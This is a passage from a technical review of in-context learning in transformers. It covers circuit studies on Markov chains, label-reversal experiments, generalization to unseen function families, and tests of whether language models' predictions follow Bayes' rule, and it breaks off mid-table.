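In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) traced the circuits inside two-layer transformers to find out what the networks compute at each stage. They trained the networks on sequences from K Markov chains, each with ten states. This setting comes from *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024), which found four phases in the networks' behavior. In each phase, the network either memorizes or generalizes, and it uses either *one-point* statistics (how often each state occurs) or *two-point* statistics (how often one state follows another).

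In the sequence A B A B A C A, four of the seven states are A, so a predictor that generalizes from one-point statistics gives A the highest probability, even though A has never followed A. A two-point predictor looks only at what followed each earlier A. That was B twice and C once, so it favors B. A memorizing predictor uses such statistics to infer which training chain produced the sequence, then applies that chain's stored transition probabilities.

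Each layer of the network contains an attention block, which moves information between positions, and a feedforward block, which processes each position separately. Gibson and colleagues disabled the connections between blocks one at a time and measured how much the predictions changed. This gave a circuit for each phase:

| Phase | Circuit |
|---|---|
| One-point generalizing | The first attention block averages over the whole sequence, and the first feedforward block turns this average into a prediction. |
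| One-point memorizing | The first attention block computes the same average. The feedforward blocks combine it with the current state to retrieve stored transition probabilities. |
| Two-point generalizing | The first attention block adds to each position a copy of the state before it. The second finds the positions where this copy matches the current state, and averages the states found there. |
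| Two-point memorizing | The first layer encodes each pair of neighboring states. The second attention block averages these codes into one vector, and the second feedforward block decodes it together with the current state. |

The two-point generalizing circuit is a *statistical induction head*, a version of a circuit first identified in large language models. Gibson and colleagues call the two-point memorizing circuit a *task recognition head*. This head's averaged vector identifies the chain. When the researchers inserted the vector from one sequence into another, the network switched to the first sequence's chain.

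Every network began in the one-point generalizing phase, and what it did next depended on K, the number of training chains. With fewer than about 94 chains, the network went on to memorize them, at first using one-point statistics and then increasingly two-point statistics. With more than 94, it abruptly formed an induction head and generalized almost optimally, but with up to an estimated 7,000 chains it later memorized them. Above 7,000, Gibson and colleagues expect the network to keep generalizing however long it is trained.

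### What sets the two thresholds

The threshold at 94 chains results from competition between two circuits, an induction head and a circuit that memorizes the chains. The induction head takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, but memorizing takes longer with more chains. The circuit that predicts better early in training gains influence over the output, and the other circuit's weights then receive smaller updates. A small early lead can therefore determine which circuit the network relies on, even if the other would eventually predict better. Among 64 networks trained on 94 chains with different random starting weights, some formed an induction head early and others never did.

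Two interventions support this explanation. When Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of the induction head without changing the network's design, the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorization by telling the network which chain it was reading, the threshold rose about tenfold.

They also explain how the induction head starts to form even though each of its attention blocks is of little use without the other. In a random chain, the next state is slightly more likely than average to be the one that came just before the current state. Attending to previous states therefore lowers the error a little from the beginning, which builds the first half of the circuit. A second small correlation builds the other half in the same way. Removing the first correlation from the training sequences slowed the growth of the first half, as the theory predicted.

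The threshold near 7,000 chains reflects the limited capacity of the network's memorizing circuit, which has to represent every chain in one vector of limited size and decode it into the right transition probabilities. In a simplified model of this circuit, removing one layer from the decoder lowered the threshold tenfold, while adding a layer to the encoder made almost no difference. The threshold also rose roughly exponentially with the size of the vector, until the vector was large enough to hold a full table of transition probabilities.

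The figure of 7,000 is an extrapolation. Gibson and colleagues measured how long generalization lasted before memorization took over, and found that this time was a constant plus a term proportional to 1/(7,000 − K)², where K is the number of chains. This term is 36 times as large at 6,000 chains as at 1,000, so observing the threshold directly would require extremely long training. A separate estimate of the limit, based on the share of chains that the networks had memorized, was about 5,000.

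The results on Markov chains suggest that speed and capacity both matter, but at different numbers of tasks. Speed seems to determine whether a network generalizes at all, and capacity whether it continues to. Earlier researchers had treated the two as alternative explanations. For example, *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (Nguyen and Nallamala, 2025) argued for speed over limited capacity.

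In the stripped-down model, the task recognition head stopped identifying stored chains when the number of training chains was very large and the vector could hold all 100 transition probabilities. It instead estimated the transition probabilities of new chains from the sequence. The same arrangement of encoder, average and decoder can therefore either select a stored task or learn a new one, depending on its size and the variety of its training data. Finding such a circuit in a language model would not be enough to show that the model selects among stored tasks.

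### How far this applies to language models

These experiments show that next-token training on a finite list of tasks can produce a general rule that works on tasks outside the list. Success on the training tasks doesn't reveal whether a network has stored those tasks or learned a general rule, and more data without more variety can make a network worse at new tasks. The experiments therefore contradict any theory that rules out one of these three results.

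The thresholds in the experiments above ranged from 94 to tens of thousands, depending on the kind of task, the size of the network and what counted as the switch, so they don't carry over to other settings. Raventós and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to divide web text into tasks and count them. They suggest that language models may still be able to solve many tasks quite unlike their training text, since a moderate number of training tasks was enough in regression.

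The small networks in the experiments saw every training task about equally often, whereas web text contains far more translation into French than translation between two rare languages. If the trade-off between loss and complexity holds for each task separately, a language model could store its most common tasks and use general procedures for the rest. It would then have no single threshold, and tests on different tasks could lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* similarly describes in-context learning as a mixture of algorithms, based on its own results, and suggests that no general claim about it is likely to hold in every setting.

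The new tasks were new only in a narrow sense, because they came from the same distribution as the training tasks, with the same number of coefficients or states and the same typical values. When Lepage and colleagues tested a network with standard state encodings on chains with fewer than 30 states, or with much more evenly spread transition probabilities, its predictions became markedly worse. Giving the states new random encodings in every sequence made the network more robust to both changes, but slightly less accurate on chains like those in training.

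## Whether examples can teach a task that pretraining did not contain

Researchers test models in two ways on tasks that differ more from their training data. They usually cannot search a language model's training data, so they alter a familiar task, most often by changing its labels, until the data is unlikely to contain it. With small networks, they train on one family of functions and test on another.

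### Demonstrations with random labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave 16 demonstrations of classification and multiple-choice tasks to six language models with 774 million to 175 billion weights. When they replaced the correct labels with random ones, performance usually fell by no more than five percentage points, and on average by 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. The models still did much better than with no demonstrations. Even labels that were always wrong preserved 92% to 100% of the benefit of demonstrations in three of four settings, though in the fourth they lowered performance by nearly ten points.

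Other changes lowered performance more. Replacing the inputs with random sentences from an unrelated source reduced it by 3 to 16 points in most settings. Using random English words as labels reduced it by 5 to 16 points when the models chose the most probable label for each input. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations mainly show the kind of input, the possible labels and the format, while the rule connecting inputs to labels comes from pretraining. The models therefore did not learn, if learning means picking up that rule from the demonstrations.

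The selection view explains the result for random labels. Suppose a model selects between only two hypotheses, "the usual labels" and "the labels reversed", and assumes a 10% error rate under either. Each correct label multiplies the odds for the usual labels by nine, and each wrong one divides them by nine. Eight correct and eight wrong labels therefore cancel out, leaving the model with its prior, which favors the usual labels. But 16 wrong labels would divide the odds by about 2 × 10¹⁵, so the model should reverse its answers. A model whose answers hardly change when the labels are wrong must either give the reversed task almost no prior weight or treat labels as very unreliable. With an assumed error rate of 45%, 16 wrong labels would divide the odds by only about 25.

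*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) re-examined these experiments and found that performance did depend on the labels in some settings. Min and colleagues acknowledge that reversing the labels in that paper's tests substantially lowered classification performance. In their own data, the largest loss from random labels was nearly 14 points, for one model on financial news.

### Reversed and meaningless labels in larger models

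In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed the labels in the demonstrations but scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the demonstrations perfectly would score 0%. With 16 demonstrations per class, reversing all the labels lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 from 90.3% to 22.5%. Small models barely changed their answers. The original GPT-3 models fell to about 50%, which is chance, but no lower. Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31%, while their instruction-tuned versions (trained further on tasks phrased as instructions) never fell below chance.

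The researchers also replaced the labels with unrelated words, such as "foo" for negative and "bar" for positive. This reduced accuracy a lot in small models but only a little in large ones. On two datasets, the smaller models in OpenAI's Codex family were near chance and the largest scored above 80%. Models almost always scored higher with meaningless labels than with reversed ones, by as much as 74 points for one medium-sized model. This makes sense if a label's usual meaning acts as a prior, because "foo" has no usual meaning to overcome.

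Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, proposed that two abilities are at work. In *task recognition*, the model uses the inputs and the labels but not their pairing:

P(output | new input, pairs) = P(output | new input, set of inputs, set of labels)

If the model only recognizes the task, shuffling the labels among the inputs would make no difference. In *task learning*, the model learns the mapping from the pairs. They measured recognition by giving the examples random labels. To measure learning, they used numbers, letters or symbols as labels, in prompts that gave no other hint of the task. They randomly reassigned these labels for every prompt because they had found that models associate "0" with "negative".

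On 16 datasets, accuracy with random labels was above chance even for models with 350 million weights, but hardly improved with larger models or more demonstrations. Accuracy with abstract labels rose with both, though more slowly on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence implies another. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with abstract labels as with the real ones. Wei and colleagues had found that the same GPT-3 model performed poorly with unrelated labels, so the size at which this ability appears evidently depends on the prompts and datasets.

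Task recognition and task learning may interfere with each other. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) tracked both abilities during pretraining and found that they compete, and that in-context learning was worse when the competition was stronger.

Later studies confirm that models can learn reversed labels, but with difficulty. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) gave LLaMA and Falcon models as many demonstrations as it could, and they were still usually less accurate with reversed labels than with normal ones. A learning algorithm with no expectations about labels would do equally well with both. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a language model learned reversed labels for financial news, but it needed many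 more examples to do this than to adopt a persona. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that state-space models and hybrids also improved when given reversed demonstrations, including two models with only 1.2 and 1.3 billion weights. This does not contradict the earlier results on small models, because a model can improve without reversing most of its answers.

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that small models cannot reverse their labels at all. On two sets of film reviews, 51.6% and 52.6% of answers matched the reversed labels, about what guessing would produce. The paper's other main evidence, a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, is uninformative because the rate counts answers that match both the true label and the reversed one, which is impossible with two labels.

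### Changing the answers or changing the questions

Li and colleagues tested the selection view against the learning view in two experiments. In the first, they left film and product reviews unchanged but replaced the answers "positive" and "negative" with "por" and "Ne", fragments of dummy Latin. They replaced the four topic labels for news stories in the same way. These tasks almost certainly never occurred in pretraining. LLaMA2-70B was near chance with few demonstrations, but with more, its F1 score (an accuracy measure that gives every class equal weight) rose above 80%, and on two of the three datasets it matched the score with normal labels. Even the smallest model, with 7 billion weights, was well above chance with 32 demonstrations. A model that could only choose among the exact tasks in its training data should have failed.

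In the second experiment, Li and colleagues kept the normal answers but transformed the text of the questions in a fixed way, including words such as "Review" and "Sentiment". LLaMA2-70B stayed near or below chance, even with as many demonstrations as fit in its context. A logistic regression on token counts, one of the simplest learning methods, reached about 50% with the same demonstrations, compared with 41% for guessing. Li and colleagues reason that the two altered tasks are essentially the same for a general learning procedure, so a model that had one should have handled both tasks.

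That reasoning applies only to a learner with no prior knowledge of language. When the answers are altered, the model can still read the reviews and has only two to four new labels to learn, but when the questions are altered, it can no longer use what it knows about reviews. Logistic regression was also only nine points above chance, so there was little for any method to learn from 32 examples. Still, the model failed to use the information they did contain. The result counts against the idea that language models contain a good general-purpose classifier, but not against the idea that they contain a learning procedure that relies on meaningful text.

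Wei and colleagues found a similar result when they used meaningless labels and swapped the input words for other words from the same prompt. When they swapped every word, even their largest models did no better than chance on almost every dataset. They point out that people would probably find this task very hard too.

Li and colleagues also tested a task that required only looking up a pair. Each demonstration mapped one word, such as a topic, to another, and the prompt already contained the pair needed for the answer. With 14 topics, LLaMA2-70B scored 59.8% when the mappings were random, 84.5% when they led to antonyms, 93.3% for related keywords and 95.8% for synonyms. Familiar relations between the words therefore improved scores even though the model could have copied the answer from the prompt.

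A linear regression trained on the same pairs scored 99.9%. Its scores on individual mappings did not correlate with the model's, which Li and colleagues count as evidence against in-context gradient descent. But the regression got nearly everything right, so its scores varied too little to show much correlation with anything. The difference in average accuracy is better evidence against it.

### Functions from a family the network has never seen

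An experimenter who trains a small network knows exactly which tasks are new to it. In *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained separate GPT-2 networks on linear functions, quadratic functions and two-layer neural networks, each with 20 inputs, and tested every network on all three families. Each network did well on new functions from the family it was trained on. On the other families, given enough examples, its error approached that of a model from its training family fitted to the same examples by gradient descent.

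For a network trained on linear functions, this means looking for the best straight line whatever the data look like. Consider the points (−2, 4), (−1, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 4), which lie on the curve y = x². The best line through the origin has the slope

(−8 − 1 + 1 + 8) / (4 + 1 + 1 + 4) = 0

so a linear predictor gives 0 for every input, however many points of this kind it sees. A predictor trained on functions of the form y = wx² finds w = 1 from a single point. The networks trained on linear functions also reproduced a known weakness of linear regression: on unfamiliar functions, their error peaked at 20 examples, where there are exactly as many examples as coefficients.

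Raising the number of linear training functions from 1,000 to a million, well past the task diversity threshold that Raventós and colleagues had found, did not improve performance on quadratic functions or neural networks. Wang and colleagues say that this refutes the earlier finding, but Raventós and colleagues tested only new linear functions, not other kinds of function. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) found that networks trained on a sufficiently diverse set of linear functions generalized even to linear functions outside the training distribution. Variety within a family of functions can therefore help a network generalize to new members of that family without helping it learn other families.

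Networks trained on several families of functions can select between them. Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, trained one network on both linear functions that used all 20 inputs and linear functions that used only two. It did almost as well on each type as a network trained on that type alone. On functions that used about four inputs, its predictions lay between those of the two specialized networks, as one would expect from averaging over hypotheses.

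They then trained a network on straight lines and cosine waves with a single input. It predicted both well but could not fit a weighted sum of the two. Its predictions were reasonable when one part of the sum dominated but erratic when both contributed substantially. The network also failed on waves with extreme frequencies. The average training frequency was 1, and only about 100 of a billion training prompts had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5.

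A Bayesian predictor would also fail on the sum if its prior contained only pure lines and pure waves. These failures therefore support the view that the network selects between families and learns within each one. They also limit the combination view, since chaining tasks differs from adding their outputs, and this network evidently had no general ability to add.

### Predicting and then retrieving

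Even if networks cannot learn tasks outside the families they were trained on, language models can still use arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar". Wang and colleagues suggest that the model first identifies which examples resemble the new input in the relevant respect, then copies their label. In their account, the first step requires a familiar rule, but the label can be anything that appears in the prompt.

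They built this task for GPT-2 networks. Each prompt has a hidden linear rule w and a hidden offset s. The label of an input x is a token with the number

floor(0.4 × w·x) + s

where "floor" means rounding down. If s is 3,000, inputs with w·x equal to 3 and 4 both get label 3,001, since 1.2 and 1.6 both round down to 1. The network has to estimate w, find an example in the same group and copy its label. The researchers tested offsets from 3,000 to 3,100, which none of the networks had seen in training. Networks trained with offsets up to 2,000 did better than those trained with offsets up to 200. Practice with many labels had evidently taught them to copy any label.

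When the researchers replaced the linear rule with a quadratic one, training on more labels no longer gave an advantage, even though the prompt still contained the correct labels. On this account, success with meaningless labels shows that a model can attach new names to a distinction it learned in pretraining. This would also explain why LLaMA2 could learn to label readable reviews "por" and "Ne" but could not learn to apply the normal labels to unreadable ones.

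Wang and colleagues tested the language model Llama-3-8B on a random linear classification task. They assigned each word one of ten labels by applying random weights to 30 of the 4,096 numbers the model uses to represent it. Accuracy stayed close to the 10% chance level with up to 1,000 examples. It was much higher in a second version that repeated the same ten word-label pairs, so that the model could answer by copying.

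Wang and colleagues attribute Llama-3-8B's failure on the first task to the task's unfamiliarity, because a GPT-2 network trained on such tasks could do them. But they gave GPT-2 an easier version, with only 20 numbers per word, while Llama-3-8B had no way to determine which 30 numbers mattered. A standard linear classifier would have to estimate 4,096 weights for each label from at most 1,000 examples, and they did not report how well one would do. The failure shows that the model can't learn this kind of rule from its word representations, but such a rule is very different from anything a text might express.

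Wei and colleagues had obtained a more positive result by writing the inputs as ordinary numbers. Each example listed 16 whole numbers between 1 and 1,000, and its label depended on whether a weighted sum exceeded a threshold. The largest Codex model reached 69% accuracy, 19 points above chance, while smaller ones were at most 9 points above. But it may not have learned the weights. Judging from the published procedure, the weights also appear to have been positive whole numbers. If they were spread evenly over the same range and the threshold was near the middle, a model could be right about 83% of the time just by checking whether the 16 numbers had a large total. The largest model could therefore have reached 69% by roughly applying a familiar distinction between large and small numbers.

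### Why the nearest trained function wins

Wang and colleagues also ask which of its training functions a network uses when none of them fits. They start from Lin and Lee's model, in which the training tasks form clusters, each with its own typical inputs and a central linear rule. For two clusters A and B, the odds after reading the prompt are

new odds of A over B = old odds × e^(Ψ_inputs + Ψ_outputs)

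Ψ_inputs is positive if the inputs in the prompt are closer to those of cluster A. The new theorem concerns Ψ_outputs, which, under some assumptions about the examples, is at least zero whenever A's central rule has a smaller average squared error on the examples than B's. Wang and colleagues call this a preference for low test error, but the error is measured on the examples in the prompt, since the answer to the final question is unknown.

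The theorem is easiest to understand when the clusters are so narrow that each contains a single rule. Bayes' rule then gives

Ψ_outputs = (E_B − E_A) / 2σ²

where E is the sum of squared errors and σ² the variance of the noise. Suppose the only training rules are y = x and y = 2x, the noise variance is 1, and the prompt contains (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9), which come from y = x². The errors of y = x add up to 0 + 4 + 36 = 40, and those of y = 2x to 1 + 0 + 9 = 10. The odds for y = 2x rise by a factor of e¹⁵, or about three million. The predictor is now almost certain of y = 2x, and for an input of 4 it predicts 8 instead of 16.

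The preference for low error therefore follows from Bayes' rule. The theorem gives only the direction of the effect, so it does not determine whether the inputs or the errors have more influence when they favor different clusters. In Lin and Lee's example of early ascent, misleading inputs had more influence.

The numerical check in the paper applies the formula for the ideal predictor, so it provides little evidence about trained networks. Separate evidence comes from a GPT-2 network trained on linear functions, quadratic functions and two-layer neural networks together. Its error on four unfamiliar families, including cubic functions and sums of linear and quadratic functions, was close to that of whichever single-family network did best. The sums are especially informative because the network had been trained on both parts, yet it did about as well as a network trained on only one family.

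Wang and colleagues report a similar preference in a language model. They gave it sentences that could be classified by sentiment, subject or location, and used the same three meaningless labels whichever criterion they chose. As the number of examples grew, the criterion that had produced the labels predicted the model's answers best.

### Formal languages with up to 100 examples

de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 on nine tasks from formal language theory, the study of strings generated by exact rules. The tasks used artificial alphabets so that the models couldn't rely on the meanings of words. The models saw up to 100 examples, and 5% of the labels were deliberately wrong, which limited accuracy to 95%. The table gives the best average over the models for any type of prompt, together with the best of three standard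 learning methods where de Wynter tested them.

| Task | Best average accuracy | Number of examples | Standard method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a string contain "abcabb"? | 94% | 50 | 87% |
| Does a path visit every point of a graph once? | 89% | 100 | not tested |
| Is a vending machine's final balance correct? | 81% | 10 | 84% |
| Does a string have an even number of zeros? | 80% | 100 | 95% |
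| Do these moves connect two parts of a path through a maze? | 77% | 100 | not tested |
| Do these operations on a stack give this result? | 73% | 50 | 72% |
| Do these moves lead through a maze? | 63% | 50 | not tested |
| Is one string the reverse of another? | 61% | 100 | 72% |
| What is the vending machine's final balance? | 16% | 5 | not tested |

Random guessing would give about 50% on every task except the last. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning meets a formal definition of learning but does not generalize robustly. Accuracy generally rose with more examples. It fell when the test strings came from a different distribution than the examples, most steeply for prompts that asked for intermediate steps. Similar tasks also produced very different results, with a 31-point gap between finding "abcabb" and checking a route through a maze.

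These figures are an imperfect measure of learning from examples. The best prompt consisted of examples alone in only one task, connecting two parts of a path. In the others it also included a description of the task, and for "abcabb" the formal rules. When de Wynter replaced the description with random words, accuracy with many examples came close to that of the intact prompts, so the examples must have conveyed much of the task by themselves. The comparison with standard methods favors those methods, which had 2,000 training examples instead of 100. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and de Wynter expects reasoning models, which the study left out, to do better.

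It is also unclear how new these tasks were. Checking for an even number of zeros is a textbook exercise, and a new alphabet does not change the rule. De Wynter argues that contamination (the presence of test material in the training data) doesn't explain the results, because the models also did well on tasks with less familiar strings. But the training data could still have included the rules, in textbooks and code, even if the strings were less familiar.

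### What makes a task new

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a new task. Li and colleagues treat sentiment classification with the labels "por" and "Ne" as new because it almost certainly never occurred in pretraining, while Wang and colleagues treat it as a familiar task with new labels. Both descriptions are correct, and measuring the model's accuracy cannot show which one to prefer.

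On the Bayesian account, a model can easily learn a mapping that was absent from its training data if the mapping belongs to a family with a reasonable prior. Suppose the model's hypothesis space includes "sentiment, with labels to be read off the examples", and every pair of labels from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens is equally likely. There are about a billion ordered pairs, so each has only about a billionth of that hypothesis's prior weight. But under that hypothesis, one example of each label is enough to identify the pair. The first appearance of each label carries log 32,000, or 10.4 nats, of surprise, and the label is predictable afterwards. Ordinary text contains many such families, because answer keys, map legends and variable names all attach arbitrary symbols to familiar things.

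A task can be new because it is absent from the training data or because it has no weight in the model's hypothesis space. In a small network, the experimenter controls the training data but has to infer the hypothesis space from the network's behavior. The two can differ, as when Garg and colleagues' networks gave weight to linear functions that were not in their training data. The experiments with meaningless labels therefore refute the selection account if "selection" means choosing from the exact tasks in the corpus, but not if it means choosing from everything to which the model gives weight. Pan and colleagues concede this when they write that task learning might be an "advanced form" of task recognition.

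When a model's training data is unknown, its success on a task cannot prove that the task was new, even in the first sense. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* reports an experiment in which models learned to identify who wrote private messages that were not in the training corpus. Wang and colleagues reply that the corpus may have contained other authorship problems. Their objection is reasonable, but one could raise it against any success, so researchers have to define the families in advance, as they do the primitives in the combination view.

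Failure is easier to interpret than success, provided that another method succeeds with the same examples. Li and colleagues included such a comparison, so their result is stronger evidence of a limit on learning than Wang and colleagues' test of Llama-3-8B, which had none, although the margin in Li and colleagues' comparison was small. Yadlowsky and colleagues withheld a whole family from the training data, which avoids the problem of not knowing what the data contained. Doing the same for a language model would require removing every text that expresses the family in any form, and a search for exact strings would miss paraphrases.

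Measuring how new a task is may be more useful than asking whether it is new. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) starts from the premise that in-context learning cannot work on tasks totally unrelated to the training tasks, but tasks can be related to many different degrees. Zhang and colleagues' bound limits an ideal predictor's excess loss to log(1/prior), which suggests one possible scale. Under this bound, an excess loss of 20 nats implies that the task had a prior of at most e⁻²⁰, or about two in a billion. One could calculate this figure for a language model without seeing its training data, but it would bound the model's prior only if the model updates roughly as Bayes' rule requires.

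## Whether predictions change as Bayes' rule requires

The claim that in-context learning is Bayesian can mean that Bayes' rule gives the ideal prediction, that a model's outputs come close to this ideal, or that the network computes a posterior to produce its outputs. Only the first claim has a general proof. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) shows that if training prompts come from a mixture of tasks, the posterior predictive has the lowest possible average loss, whatever the network's design. The proof does not establish how close real networks come to this ideal. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that the theorem of Xie and colleagues does not show that arbitrary natural-language prompts produce Bayesian inference. The other two claims need evidence from actual networks, and most of that evidence concerns outputs.

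### What a Bayesian predictor must do

Suppose a predictor assumes that a series of flips comes from one coin, with a uniform prior over its chance of heads. As with the urns, its prediction after n flips with h heads is

P(heads) = (h + 1) / (n + 2)

The order of the flips makes no difference. The sequence heads, heads, tails has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and tails, heads, heads has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12. After either sequence, the predictor gives heads a probability of 3/5. A predictor is *exchangeable* if reordering a sequence never changes its probability. De Finetti proved that any predictor that is exchangeable for sequences of every length makes the same predictions as a Bayesian one that has a prior over some hidden quantity and treats the observations as independent given that quantity.

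Exchangeability also restricts how predictions can change when the predictor continues the sequence itself. After two heads and one tail, it gives heads a probability of 0.6. It then draws a flip from this prediction and adds the result to the sequence. The next prediction is 4/6 if the flip is heads, which has probability 0.6, and 3/6 if it is tails, which has probability 0.4. The average is 0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6, the same as before. A generated flip contains no new information about the coin, so it can change individual predictions but not their average. Under this *martingale property*, the expected prediction for any later flip, given the data so far, equals the prediction for the next one. A predictor that moved to 0.75 after heads and 0.5 after tails would violate it, because the average would rise to 0.65.

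Finally, uncertainty about the coin must shrink at the right rate. If half the flips are heads, the posterior for the chance of heads has a standard deviation of 0.069 after 50 flips and 0.035 after 200, so four times the data roughly halves it. A single prediction isn't enough to measure this uncertainty, since a predictor that puts all its probability on a fair coin and one that spreads it evenly over every possible bias both predict 0.5. But if each predictor generates many continuations of the sequence, the share of heads will vary more across the second predictor's continuations.

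### Tests on language models

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, turned these requirements into tests. They had language models continue sequences of coin flips, numbers from a normal distribution, and short records of whether patients had a symptom and a disease. They tested Llama 2 and Mistral models with 7 billion weights, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4.

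One test checked whether the average generated value stayed the same along the continuation. Another checked whether each value was as strongly related to distant later values as to the next one. A model that just tended to repeat its last flip would fail this test. Falck and colleagues compared the results with the range of results a Bayesian predictor produced under the same procedure.

When the models continued 50 coin flips with 25 of their own, most passed. The main exception was GPT-4, which failed for coins with a 30% and a 50% chance of heads. Failures became more common when the models generated 100 flips. When the models continued 100 normally distributed numbers with 50 of their own, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. On the patient records, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 deviated from the Bayesian range. As the number of coin flips grew, uncertainty shrank too slowly in Llama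 2 and GPT-3.5, while Mistral and the larger GPT-3 came closer to the right rate. Falck and colleagues conclude that the experiments falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

The failures on long continuations are the weakest part of this evidence, because small errors accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of straying from the task at each step will stray in 22% of 25-step continuations and 63% of 100-step continuations. Falck and colleagues acknowledge this and removed outliers because of it. The failures on numbers and patient records are stronger evidence, because those continuations were only half as long as the data in the prompt.

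The tests rule out only a Bayesian predictor that treats order as uninformative. The experimenters knew that order was irrelevant, but a model has to infer this from the prompt, and in ordinary text order usually matters. Consider a predictor that expects someone to swap the coin for a random new one before 10% of flips. If it is certain that the present coin lands heads 70% of the time, it predicts 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.68 for the next flip, but only 0.57 for the tenth. Its predictions drift even though it follows Bayes' rule exactly. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) similarly warns that its own tests do not rule out that some Bayesian prior could have produced the revisions it observed.

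However, if we allow any prior, including one in which order matters in whatever way fits the model's answers, the Bayesian account no longer predicts much. This defense also leaves the practical problem unsolved. Falck and colleagues describe a drug company that reviews a trial halfway through and uses a language model to fill in the remaining patients' data, to help decide whether to stop early. If the model's predictions depend on the order in which it fills in the patients, the company has no reason to trust one order over another.

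### What sensitivity to order costs

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models are not exchangeable and ask how much worse this makes their predictions. They measure the KL divergence of a model's prediction from the ideal Bayesian one, which equals the extra loss the model can expect. This splits into two parts:

average extra loss of a single order = extra loss of the average prediction over all orders + cost of using only one order

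Suppose the ideal probability of heads is 0.6, and a model predicts 0.5 when it reads the flips in one order and 0.7 when it reads them in another. Its predictions average 0.6, but a user who supplies only one of the orders loses about 0.03 bits per prediction. The paper's title refers to this kind of case.

In tests on sequences of 256 random symbols, the extra loss was small. With two possible symbols, it was 0.020 bits per prediction for the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model and 0.011 for the 14-billion-weight one. Chlon and colleagues mixed 1% of a uniform distribution into the predictions before calculating the loss. But after 256 observations, a predictor that used only the observed frequencies would also come very close to the ideal.

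Shorter sequences are more informative. After four observations, the smaller model's prediction, averaged over orders, was 0.134 bits closer to the Bayesian prediction than to the raw frequencies. Much of this margin arises because raw frequencies assign zero probability to symbols that have not yet appeared. Adding one to each count reduces the margin to 0.017 bits. Since adding one is itself Bayesian prediction with a uniform prior, the comparison rules out little besides raw frequencies. A regression test gives better support for Bayesian prediction. With four examples, the model's predictions were closer to the Bayesian distribution, which is wider when data are scarce, than to a fixed-width distribution centered on the least-squares line.

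Averaging predictions over several orders helped more in some tests than in others. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, averaging over 16 orders of the demonstrations lowered the loss by only 0.0023 nats, from about 0.72. When Chlon and colleagues reordered pieces of evidence for factual questions, the gain from averaging was 0.10 nats per token for the smaller Qwen model and 0.01 for Llama 3.1 8B.

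Predictions can also differ noticeably between orders even when the average loss is low. Chlon and colleagues prove that the mean squared difference between two orders' predictions is at most twice the average extra loss in nats. For a loss of 0.020 bits, this allows a typical difference of up to 17 percentage points in the probability of heads. "Bayesian in expectation" is therefore a weaker property than it may seem, because averaging over orders brings any predictor closer to the ideal if its errors cancel out.

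Much of the sensitivity to the order of demonstrations comes from the codes that mark each token's position in a transformer's prompt. When Chlon and colleagues gave every demonstration the same position codes, the variance of the smaller Qwen model's predictions across orderings fell by a factor of 21, although its loss rose slightly.

### Poor priors and poor updating

A predictor that follows Bayes' rule can still be wrong because it started with a bad prior, but this error shrinks as it sees more data. Suppose a model initially expects 70% heads and gives that expectation the weight of ten observed flips, while the coin lands heads 20% of the time. After ten flips with two heads, it predicts (7 + 2)/20, or 0.45. After 100 flips with 20 heads it predicts 0.25, and after 1,000 flips with 200 heads, 0.205.

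In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) attribute most of the deviation from Bayes' rule in small open models to poor priors, not poor updating. With no flips in the prompt, all of the models favored heads. Stating the coin's bias helped little, and models without instruction tuning still gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80% whatever bias the prompt stated. Including actual flips helped more. Three flips considerably improved the predictions of Llama 3.1 8B, though even 100 did not remove the error completely.

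One of their experiments complicates this conclusion. They gave the models 50 flips of a coin with a 75% chance of heads, followed by 50 flips of a coin with a 25% chance. A Bayesian update that gradually discounts earlier flips described the models' predictions best. It keeps counts of heads and tails and multiplies both by a factor γ before adding each new flip, so γ = 1 gives the ordinary Bayesian update. If γ is below 1, the total count approaches 1/(1 − γ) as flips accumulate, and in the long run the predictor behaves as if it had seen only about that many flips.

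| Model | Best-fitting γ | Effective number of flips in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.49 | 2.0 |
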